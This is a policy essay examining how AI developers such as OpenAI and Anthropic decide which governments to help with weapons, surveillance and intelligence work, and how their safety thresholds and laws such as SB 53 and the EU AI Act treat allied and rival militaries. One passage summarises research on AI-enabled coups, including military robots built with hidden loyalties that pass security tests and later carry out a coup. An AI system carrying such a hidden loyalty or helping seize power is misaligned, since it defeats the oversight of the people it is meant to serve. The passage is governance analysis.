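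Whether a system strengthens deterrence depends largely on what it does. Better protection for a country's missiles and command networks allows it to wait during a crisis, while software that finds an enemy's submarines may give the enemy a reason to fire first. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat attempts to find submarines. But they warn that even an unjustified fear of attack could make governments quicker to shoot. This danger exists whether the submarines are American or Chinese. The deterrence argument can therefore justify helping an ally protect its forces, but it also supports refusing to help any state with weapons that threaten another's ability to retaliate.

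Even after these replies, a developer has good reasons to refuse to help any state with biological or chemical weapons, and to keep poorly tested models out of any army's targeting. Under the actor-neutral arguments, a developer asked to help with an ordinary missile must count the likely harm and the rival's reaction even when the customer is its own government, but the total may differ between governments.

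## The case for judging governments by their institutions and conduct

A company that counts the harm from every state's weapons, including its own government's, still has to estimate how likely each state is to misuse them. People who hold the fourth position base that estimate on whether each government obeys its own laws, whether courts and legislators can find out what its armed forces do with AI and stop it, and how it has used force before. Any government could pass or fail this test, including the developer's own, and one that fails now could pass later.

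Supporters of the entente strategy and supporters of the Pentagon both end up citing accountability when asked why a Chinese engineer should not arm China. If accountability is what matters, a company should assess it directly in each government, because nationality is only a rough guide to it. Some American allies hold no meaningful elections, and a democratic government can stop obeying its courts. Judging governments by their institutions and conduct also gives reasons that the Chinese engineer could accept, since she could apply the same test to China and the United States and reach the same result as an American.

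Someone still has to decide whether a government's institutions and conduct meet the criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such criteria, and both make most of those decisions themselves.

### OpenAI's partnership principles

OpenAI published its principles on 8 July 2026. It first held sessions with staff and hired David Kris, a national security expert, to guide the process and give his independent judgement. The principles cover all its national security and police work, including the contract with the Department of War. The eight countries it named as new cyber-defence partners are all democracies, so the harder parts of the principles have not yet been tested publicly.

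OpenAI gives the United States "a distinctive role" partly because it is the company's home jurisdiction, where laws and institutions hold the company to account. This explains why OpenAI deals with Washington, but a Chinese developer could say the same about Beijing. It also does not show that American use is less dangerous. OpenAI's other reason is that the United States and many of its allies have been the main democratic counterweight to authoritarian power. That depends on how they behave, so it could stop being true. OpenAI does not explain what would happen to the distinctive role in that case.

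OpenAI expects to give priority to key American allies and partners, but it says that alliance status "is not enough on its own" and that some important partners may not fit a framework built on democracy. For those countries, it says, strategic alignment may matter but should not decide the question by itself. The other considerations are democratic governance, individual and human rights, oversight, the strength of the law, and the risks of the particular deployment. OpenAI does not rank these or set a minimum for any of them, so alignment could still decide the question for a government that does badly on all the others.

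OpenAI also refuses to base its limits on whether an operation is offensive or defensive, because the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose and context. This is plainly right for individual operations, since a country repelling an invasion has to attack the invader's artillery. But OpenAI applies the point to strategy as well as tactics. It is often fairly clear who started a war, so a company could refuse to help a government launch an invasion without classifying each strike as offensive or defensive.

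OpenAI lists uses that it will not support for any partner, including mass domestic surveillance and automated decisions about a person's liberty, safety or legal status. It also excludes help with genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and with getting around elections, audits or other checks on officials. The list does not exclude weapons design. OpenAI may support targeting, but it promises closer scrutiny of systems that bear directly on the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot if people have decided the type of target, the area and the time limit. This looks looser than the Pentagon contract, which forbids using the models to direct autonomous weapons, although OpenAI calls the two consistent.

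OpenAI compares its procedure to common law, because each decision about a partner will guide later ones. But courts publish their judgments, while OpenAI promises only to share its precedents with "the company". Outsiders therefore could not check whether a monarchy and a republic had received the same answer to the same request. This is a serious weakness, since much of the appeal of judging governments by their institutions is that it treats them alike.

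### Anthropic's weapons ban and its exceptions

Anthropic's ban on weapons work applies to every user by default, but the company can tailor it by contract for a government. The wording in force since 12 November 2026 explicitly covers guidance and control software, the components that make weapons work, and the arming of drones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. The policy does not exclude whole industries, so a missile manufacturer may still use Claude for its payroll.

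Anthropic's help page on exceptions lists five factors that the company weighs. The most relevant to judging a government by its institutions are the agency's legal powers and its democratic oversight, which includes legislative and regulatory constraints. Anthropic names no country or alliance there, so on paper the American government has no advantage.

Anthropic dated the page 16 March 2026, and the wording was the same on 2 June. It has since rewritten the usage policy that the page modifies, so it may have revised the exceptions too. The main terms have been fairly stable since 2024, when Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions for lawful foreign intelligence analysis and kept the ban on designing or using weapons. The 2024 list of remaining bans did not include domestic surveillance, which the 2026 page names.

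| | OpenAI's principles | Anthropic's exceptions page |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the United States | Counts, but is not enough | Not mentioned |
| Designing weapons | Not excluded | Banned |
| Cyber operations | Offence and defence both possible | "Malicious" operations banned |
| Foreign intelligence | Possible | Possible, within the law |
| Surveillance at home | Mass surveillance banned | Banned |
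| If a government's conduct worsens | OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership | No stated procedure |

These criteria are a weak guide to what Anthropic will sign. Its terms for national security customers already allowed offensive cyber operations before its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, also listed "modeling and simulation" among the department's uses of Claude, without saying whether he meant simulation for logistics or for weapons design.

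### A democracy planning a war of aggression

Suppose an elected government with independent courts secretly plans to invade a neighbour that has not attacked it. Its defence ministry asks for help analysing the neighbour's air defences and speeding up the development of a missile that can get past them.

This government would probably pass OpenAI's institutional test. OpenAI holds that decisions about using force "belong to" governments that answer to their publics and act within the rule of law. Its list of exclusions covers crimes committed during a war but does not name aggression, the crime of starting one. International law treats aggression as a separate crime, which a government can commit even if its army takes great care to spare civilians.

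OpenAI could still find grounds to refuse. It won't support breaking the laws that govern public authority, which would rule out helping a president who went to war without a constitutionally required vote. If the legislature approved the war, OpenAI would have to rely on its promise not to help governments evade "legal obligations". The United Nations Charter forbids most uses of force between states, but OpenAI does not specify whether those obligations include the Charter. This situation is plausible, since Congress authorised force against Iraq in 2002 and the House of Commons backed the invasion the following year.

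Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, argues that the national security exceptions in international law should cover national defence but not wars of aggression. Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, is writing about agreements between states, but a company could close the gap by adding the same exclusion to its own list.

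Under Anthropic's general policy, the ministry would get no help with the missile, because no user does. Anthropic also forbids users to disrupt power grids, break into networks without permission or interfere with military bases, all of which an invader would probably want to do. The same bans would apply to the country under attack, so it could not use Claude to improve the weapons it needed to defend itself.

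Under Anthropic's exceptions, an aggressor could get help with intelligence. One use Anthropic described in 2024 was advance warning of military activities, "opening a window for diplomacy". The same analysis of troop movements could show an invader where its neighbour's border was weakest. Anthropic's criteria concern the agency and the safeguards, so a well-supervised agency could meet them while preparing an unjust war.

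### An allied monarchy

A customer might be a hereditary ruler who governs without an elected parliament and hosts an American air base. Britain and Norway are monarchies too, but their elected governments would raise no special difficulty under either company's criteria.

Under OpenAI's principles, the air base does not decide the case alone. The decision also depends on the other factors, and probably most on the risks of the deployment. Helping the kingdom protect its water supply from hackers could well be acceptable, while helping with an air campaign would be much harder to justify. OpenAI also says that it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". It is hard to see who could oversee them in a state whose ruler appoints the judges and auditors. But OpenAI does not require the overseer to be independent of the ruler, so it could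 accept an official who reports to him.

OpenAI leaves decisions about force to governments that are accountable to their publics. Because this government isn't, OpenAI would also have to judge the ruler's wars itself, although it says that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

Anthropic would count the monarchy's lack of democratic oversight against it, but oversight is one of five factors and has no stated minimum. Legal powers are a poor test here because an absolute ruler can give his intelligence service any powers he likes. If Anthropic kept to the exceptions page, it would refuse to help with the missile but might agree to foreign intelligence analysis. When a government jails its critics, its foreign intelligence work can include tracking exiles, and Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance does not clearly protect a dissident who has fled to London.

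A government can also have good institutions and a bad record of conduct, or the reverse. A monarchy that has attacked nobody for 50 years might be a safer customer for missile defence than an elected government that has invaded several countries. Neither company lists a government's record of wars among its criteria, though OpenAI's reference to human rights might cover it. Neither has indicated whether institutions or conduct should count for more when the two conflict.

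### A democracy losing its checks

A democracy can also pass the test when it signs a contract and deteriorate afterwards. For example, a leader might win a fair election, then dismiss the inspectors who oversee the armed forces and ignore court orders.

OpenAI has planned for this better than Anthropic has. OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership, or reconsider whether the government qualifies at all, in response to "sustained or systemic misalignment". Its ban on using AI to get around elections and oversight applies from the first day. But OpenAI could wait a long time before calling a problem "sustained", and "may" leaves it free to do nothing. Cutting off a cloud service prevents further help, but the government keeps any missile design it has already finished. Anthropic's criteria are for deciding whether to grant an exception. Its page asks agencies for "ongoing dialogue",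 which might reveal trouble, but does not commit the company to repeating its assessment.

A company could do better by naming triggers in advance, such as a government defying a final court order or cancelling an election. It would then have less room to excuse a customer whose money it needed.

Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, draws on three decades of work in fragile and post-conflict countries to describe how such a decline tends to go. Emergency powers outlast the emergency, and surveillance meant for terrorists spreads to political opponents. His experience suggests signs that a company could watch for, though it does not prove that the United States will follow the same path. A company might miss these signs in secret work, and the public would be even less likely to notice them. Ryan therefore wants independent reviewers with security clearance to verify that the safeguards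 in classified systems work, and developers to publish which contract terms they have included and which they have waived.

Some evidence suggests that a company will apply its rules to its own government. In September 2025 two senior officials told Semafor that Anthropic had turned down contractors who worked with federal law enforcement, because its policy prohibits surveillance. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency. The officials complained that Anthropic had not defined "domestic surveillance" and suspected that politics influenced how it enforced the rule. Anthropic declined to comment. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because a company that leaves its central term undefined can be strict with governments it dislikes and lenient with others.

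### When the home government is the threat

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed cooperation from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Amodei makes the same point when he warns about drone armies with only a few operators.

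Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove that check. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials or executives could keep exclusive access to systems that surpass people at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gather enough power to take over.

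The risk of exclusive access applies directly to military uplift, because a secret programme could give one office abilities that no court, legislator or rival agency has. A developer that asks only how its government will behave abroad ignores the risk to that government's own citizens, who may be in more danger from it, since it controls the nearest army, than from a foreign state.

None of this is a reason to refuse all governments. Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties and share their strongest models with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A company that refused everyone would keep the most powerful systems to itself, which is one of the situations they fear. OpenAI warns that giving powerful AI to "any government" risks concentrating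 power, and offers to help courts, auditors and lawmakers learn how to oversee it. That offer won't help much if the overseers can't see the classified work, and OpenAI accepts that its own view of such work may be limited.

Like Amodei's forecast about military power, the argument applies much more to future systems than to present ones. It supports settling the conditions for far more capable systems before governments depend on them, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse an ordinary defence contract in 2026.

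### People outside the border

A government can pass every test of accountability at home and still spy on people abroad. Irion objects that the dispute over military surveillance was almost entirely about Americans. The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution protects domestic communications, but Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and an executive order authorise the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the PRISM programme was collecting users' data from American internet companies on a large scale. Irion fears that AI will greatly expand such surveillance, and cites the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud platform to store and analyse millions of Palestinians' phone calls.

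The companies' terms support her argument. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" while calling mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". OpenAI defines domestic surveillance as a government's mass surveillance of its own population or of others within its jurisdiction. This definition would protect a German student in Chicago from the American government, but not her parents in Berlin. Anthropic's general policy protects more people because it bans tracking anyone without their consent, wherever they live. Foreigners lose that protection when Anthropic grants an agency an exception.

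The best defence of the distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance is that leaders who can watch every opponent, journalist and judge at home may become impossible to correct or remove. Watching foreigners does not usually have that effect, and it sometimes prevents attacks. This is a good reason for stricter rules at home, but not for unlimited mass surveillance abroad. The distinction also leaves a loophole, since two allied governments could each watch the other's citizens and exchange the results.

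Irion does not trust companies to close the gap. She expects contractual limits to fail and thinks only restrictions built into a model would reliably deter mass surveillance. She wants binding international rules on privacy, and she wants the European Union to demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data as Americans have. Restrictions built into a model might make equal treatment more likely anyway, because a model sorting phone records often can't identify the callers' country.

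The argument for stricter limits at home does not carry over to weapons, because the foreigners a missile kills have no vote in the country that fires it. A company that examines only how well a government answers to its own citizens will therefore poorly estimate the harm the weapons do to everyone else.

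## Do safety thresholds treat allied and rival weapons programs alike?

If a missile's foreign victims matter regardless of who fires it, a developer's safety framework is the natural place to consider them. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so it doesn't need to mention a country, and none of the thresholds published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind names one. But most of them also assume something about who would misuse the model. The company then decides which of its customers fit that description, and a weapons program can escape scrutiny because nobody asks whether it fits.

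### How state programs left Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) added state weapons programs to the company's safety thresholds. It had two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use these weapons. It reached the higher one, CBRN-4, if it could "substantially uplift" the work of "moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams, for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing processes. Anthropic did not say which states it meant, so read literally, the threshold covered a friendly government's program as well as a hostile one's.

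Anthropic gave up little by making the threshold neutral. The words "moderately resourced" exclude the largest programs, such as that of the American nuclear weapons agency, which spends more than $20 billion a year. The United States has also renounced biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 covered only biology. A model met it if it enabled people with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The American weapons programs most likely to want help therefore fell outside the threshold because of their size or their subject. There is a decent reason to exclude the largest programs, since they employ the leading experts and gain less from a model, but it applies equally to Russia and China.

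Version 2.1 also gave the American government a role that no other state had. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever a model needed more than its basic protections. If it kept a model from public release, it expected to share the test results with American officials instead. An American company would naturally warn its own government first, but this would not help if the state program of concern were American.

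The rules on theft relied on a similar assumption. At the level of protection above the basic one, Anthropic committed to guarding its model weights against criminals, terrorists and state hackers running broad, untargeted campaigns, but not against state hackers who targeted Anthropic specifically. It expected its tests to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), published that May, kept the wording on state programs and also excluded insiders working for a foreign state from the threats this level had to stop. By then the Pentagon already had Claude Gov. So Anthropic was selling the American government a model because it would help, while assuming that a government that stole such a model would gain little that mattered. Both judgements could be right, since the one about theft concerned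 catastrophic weapons, but Anthropic had no threshold for lesser gains.

Anthropic removed the reference to state programs when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covers help to "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The rewrite also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds. Nothing public suggests that the dispute with Hegseth influenced it. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, but a rewrite of that size takes months.

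The wording changed again in May, a revision that Anthropic (2026) said would "better track the threat model of concern". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the test is whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. This means that a "well-resourced team" could use it to design and release a new chemical or biological weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top universities.

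| Version | Who receives the help | Weapons covered | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | "Moderately resourced state programs" | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Not specified in the threshold |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Chemical, biological | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A "well-resourced team" | Chemical, biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

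The current threshold can still apply to a government program, since that is a well-resourced team, but the budget of millions it describes fits a terrorist group or a small company better than a defence ministry. The substitution test also excludes the uplift that a large, established program would get. A state that already employs several of the world's leading specialists doesn't need a substitute for them, even if a model makes each of them work several times faster. Version 2.1 counted that acceleration as dangerous, but version 3.4 does not clearly do so. The change matters little for deciding whom to help with biological weapons, since a developer has good reasons to refuse every state, but it shows that Anthropic has moved away from measuring what governments gain.

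Anthropic's plans still include governments as attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a project to stay ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams trying to get past its filters. In October 2026 the company reported that it had finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters and had compared it with the work of outside bounty hunters. It did not specify any nationality here either. This scenario covers only states that try to break through the safeguards, but a government customer can ask Anthropic to adjust them.

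### Weapons development, named but not tested

Only one of Anthropic's thresholds, "automated R&D in key domains", covers conventional weapons. It applies to AI that can fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of these fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

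The definition applies regardless of whose research it is. An American breakthrough in missile design that upset the balance of power would count as much as a Chinese one. This is hard to reconcile with the entente strategy, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to use AI to gain a decisive military lead. A lead large enough to isolate every holdout would disrupt the balance of power by any ordinary reading, even if, as Amodei could argue, it made the world more stable. On this point, Anthropic's policy is closer to the actor-neutral position than Amodei is.

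For now, though, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It gives three reasons: today's models are probably best at this kind of work, it is easier to assess, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. These are sensible reasons to start with AI research, but Anthropic has since revised the threshold twice, in April and July 2026, and both times refined the measure of AI research without adding one for weapons.

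Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years of progress in one, for reasons that probably include automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain in all. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

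METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, also checked the measurement. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Readers can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

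Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models were below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

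None of the three companies has published anything comparable for weapons research. A similar threshold would be easy to state. A model would reach it when weapons engineers, with its help, finished two years of work in one. In the hypothetical missile example, the engineers finished 24 months of work in 6, four times their old speed.

Measuring how much a model speeds up weapons work is difficult because much of the work is secret, American export law restricts who may see technical data about missiles, and designs eventually need flight tests. But a developer could give two groups of engineers the same unclassified tasks, such as writing guidance code for a simulated aircraft or modelling the airflow over a wing, and let only one group use the model. The Pentagon probably measures some of these gains already. As a buyer, though, it has little reason to treat a faster weapons program as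 a warning sign, and would report it as a success.

Anthropic lists weapons development as a field where fast progress could threaten international security, but doesn't test for it. One possible defence is that conventional weapons don't belong in a policy about catastrophes, because one missile might kill dozens of people and an engineered pandemic could kill millions. That is a fair reason for testing biology first, but it doesn't explain leaving weapons development untested. A better defence is the one Anthropic gave when it added an AI research threshold in 2024, that automated AI research could be an "early warning sign" of the ability to automate research in other fields. If that is right, the filing of 10 November was the warning, and tests of weapons research should follow.

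The declaration does not seem to limit what Anthropic may do for a military customer. For each threshold, the company publishes its own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. For this threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation does not exempt the American armed forces. Anthropic's own plans are to protect its weights, log its internal AI development, test its models' behaviour and filters, and publish risk reports for outside review, none of which restricts a government's use of Claude.

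Anthropic followed the same pattern in November. Mathur reports that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and built highly restricted computing clusters, which make model weights harder to steal. But without a test for weapons research, the officer who reviews major contracts has no measurement to compare a missile contract with.

### Who counts as a threat to model weights

Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research in a key domain, developers protect their weights to roughly the fourth of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, which should stop most hacking operations by the leading cyber powers. It recommends defending against the strongest plausible threat actors outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime", so members of such a regime would not have to defend their weights against one another.

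The reasoning is that stolen weights are most dangerous when the thief can run the model without safeguards. A developer that follows the same safety rules as its victim, under inspection, would do less damage with them. The condition doesn't depend on nationality, so a Chinese laboratory that followed the rules and accepted credible inspections would qualify. This is a rare case of a company proposing to judge others by their conduct, on terms a Chinese engineer could accept. The condition has been in the policy since version 3.0.

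The credible-regime condition is hard to apply yet because no such regime exists. Anthropic hopes that independent bodies will eventually decide which developers have made an adequate case for safety, and that countries will harmonise their standards. Until then, each company decides for itself which actors to treat as threats. Read literally, the condition would also put the American government, like everyone else, outside any credible regime for now. Anthropic has not needed to plan for theft by the Pentagon, because the Pentagon had Claude installed on its own classified systems.

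Membership in the regime would also be no evidence of how a country uses its armed forces. A country could test its models, guard its weights and open its laboratories to inspectors while using the same models to design better missiles. Membership would be good evidence that it handles AI carefully, but a poor basis for a company to decide which weapons programs to help.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

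OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the lower level ("High") if it could help novices with a basic technical background make a known threat, and the higher level ("Critical") if it could help experts develop a highly dangerous new one. Those experts could work for a state, but the framework does not single out state programs. The cybersecurity levels depend on what the model can do against well-defended targets, whoever directs it.

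OpenAI also published the conditions a risk must meet before the company sets a threshold for it. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Faster weapons research arguably meets most of these conditions. A war can easily kill thousands, the controlled comparison of engineers described above would measure the gain, and no tool in 2021 could write and debug simulation code as today's models do. It may not meet the last condition, because weapons take years to build and other governments usually have time to respond. That would be a reasonable argument for leaving out every country's conventional weapons, but OpenAI has not published it.

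On CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is concerned with "low to medium resourced actors", which would cover a terrorist group and perhaps a poor state, but hardly the United States, Russia or China. Its cybersecurity threshold does not describe the attacker. Neither this framework nor OpenAI's requires the company to measure whether its models speed up any customer's work on drones or missiles.

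All three companies therefore pay most attention to actors who lack expertise. This is defensible in terms of uplift, because a novice who couldn't have made a weapon at all gains more than a specialist who could. But the size of the gain is only part of expected harm. A top-tier weapons program that gains a little may already have the factories, aircraft and soldiers to make use of it, which a novice usually lacks.

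### What the law leaves out

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI regulation, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Both laws deal with military use more openly than the companies do, but in different ways.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity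 of the federal government".

The exclusion covers only the US federal government, so it favors the home country but not its allies. If a model gives expert help to an American warhead program, the risk falls outside the definition as long as the work is lawful, but the same help to a British program could fall inside it. The reason is probably constitutional, since US states have little power to regulate the federal government, and California lawmakers may not have meant that federal weapons are harmless. Even so, the law does not require the developer to assess them.

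The federal exclusion hardly matters for ordinary missiles, because helping a person design one is not on the list, whichever country asks. It matters more for autonomous weapons. A machine that killed 60 people without human oversight might meet the definition if the killings would have been murder. A lawful American strike would not be murder, and the federal exclusion would cover it anyway.

Anthropic chose not to adopt the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 for its own policy. Version 3.4 uses the term in its plain meaning, for example a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic deals with SB 53 in other documents. The policy as written therefore has no exemption for the federal government, and Anthropic can't cite California's wording to explain why it leaves American weapons work out of its assessments.

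The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved. The exclusion makes no distinction between countries, so it treats allies and rivals alike. Lawmakers justified it on the grounds that national security belongs to the member states and that public international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

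The Act still covers a system sold for both civilian and military purposes. The separate duties on makers of the strongest general-purpose models also apply to the model, not to each product built on it. A developer that sells one model to hospitals and to an army therefore probably still has to assess the model's risks, but the Act gives it no reason to consider what the army gains from it.

| Text | Who might cause the harm | Conventional weapons research | Exclusion for governments |
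|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Science graduates up to users backed by top-tier states | Named but not tested | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices and experts | No category | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Low to medium resourced actors, for CBRN weapons | No category | None |
| SB 53 | Anyone | Not listed | Lawful activity of the US federal government |
| EU AI Act | Anyone | Outside the Act if purely military | Purely military systems of any country |

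### The filter and the weapons laboratories

Nuclear weapons show that a neutral safeguard can exist alongside unequal practice. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that automatically detects questions whose answers could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It developed the classifier with U.S. national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier was 96% accurate at separating worrying questions from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power and medicine. The classifier examines the conversation, so a question about warhead design should trigger it whether the user is in the United States or Norway.

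A month earlier, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had announced that it would make Claude available to about 10,000 staff. The laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads, listed nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit. OpenAI had already agreed, in January 2025, to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for use by all three American weapons laboratories. OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and said that researchers with security clearances would review the uses. The NNSA, which helped Anthropic build the filter, is also responsible for all three laboratories. Trump's order of February 2026 may have interrupted Livermore's use of Claude.

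The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992. Its laboratories use simulations to certify that old warheads still work and to design replacements. An AI model that improves simulation code therefore helps with both, even if the contract mentions only safety. Without more detail from the laboratories, outsiders can't tell how much the model helps the warhead program. But Anthropic would not give a Chinese weapons laboratory the same help.

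Supporters of the arrangement can argue that the filter is there to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and that helping Livermore doesn't create a new nuclear power because the United States already has thousands of warheads. The same reason would permit helping Russia and China, which also have the bomb. Two other reasons do distinguish between the countries. American law makes it a crime to share secret nuclear weapons data with foreign governments without authorisation, so a company can't lawfully treat Livermore and its Chinese counterpart alike. A company may also trust the American government more, which is a judgement about the chance of harmful use and needs the same evidence as any other.

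None of Anthropic's current thresholds specifically covers nuclear weapons, which makes the legal and contractual rules more important. Until February 2026, CBRN-4 covered uplift to nuclear programs, at least in principle. Anthropic may well keep the filter running, but its ban on nuclear weapons work now rests mainly on its usage policy, which a government contract can change. OpenAI treats nuclear risk as a subject for research. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind had a nuclear threshold that could apply before a sale, and that threshold concerned poorly or moderately resourced actors, which would exclude Livermore and Los Alamos.

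### Neutral in wording, unequal in application

The wording of the companies' thresholds does not distinguish between countries. A model that crosses a biological weapons threshold has crossed it wherever it is used, and the company then has to strengthen its protections for everyone. However, much of this neutrality exists because the thresholds do not mention the work that allied militaries most want. SB 53 is not neutral even in wording, while the EU's AI Act is neutral between countries because it leaves purely military systems to other law.

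The companies don't apply the thresholds neutrally. Each company decides who counts as a "threat actor", and none has said publicly that its own government's weapons program could be one. The exemptions also favor allies. Version 2.1 allowed Anthropic to reduce safeguards for "trusted users" if vetting, access controls and monitoring gave equivalent assurance. In October 2024, the company said it planned to judge such users by their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their project was. Neither criterion mentions nationality, but a laboratory in Shanghai can't apply because Anthropic doesn't sell there.

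A company can justify supplying some militaries and not others, but it is harder to defend measuring the danger of some weapons and not others. For biological weapons, the companies test their models because they worry about people they would never knowingly serve. For missiles and drones, where the likely users include paying customers, they publish no tests. A developer that wanted to apply its thresholds evenly could measure the uplift to weapons research before supplying any military, state which customers it had exempted and why, and give both documents to the officer who reviews the contract. It might still supply the Pentagon and refuse Beijing because it thinks the chance of harmful use is different, but it would know roughly how many months its help was cutting from the missile's development.

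## Who counts as an ally, and who decides?

A developer that supplies the Pentagon and refuses Beijing has settled the two easiest cases. Most governments fall somewhere between them, so the company needs a way to decide which ones to supply. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each set public limits, using different criteria. In June 2026 the United States government set its own limit, which excluded every ally for 18 days.

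### Three company lists

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them. Its terms banned military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors. It extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

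Meta chose allies of the United States. The countries it named are all democracies, but it published no standard that a government had to meet to join or stay on the list. The list also restricts use much less than it appears to, because an army could ignore Meta's terms and run the same model. The exception is mainly an assurance to law-abiding ministries and their suppliers that the company won't object.

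Anthropic's rule of September 2025 defines whom the company excludes. Anthropic already refused to sell in China and several other countries, and the rule extended this to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those countries, wherever the company itself operated. Anthropic reasoned that such governments can compel the firms they control to hand over data or help their intelligence services. The rule excludes a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group but not a firm owned by the Emirati state, because Anthropic sells in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Emirati firm would be an ordinary customer, still subject to the usage policy's ban on weapons work.

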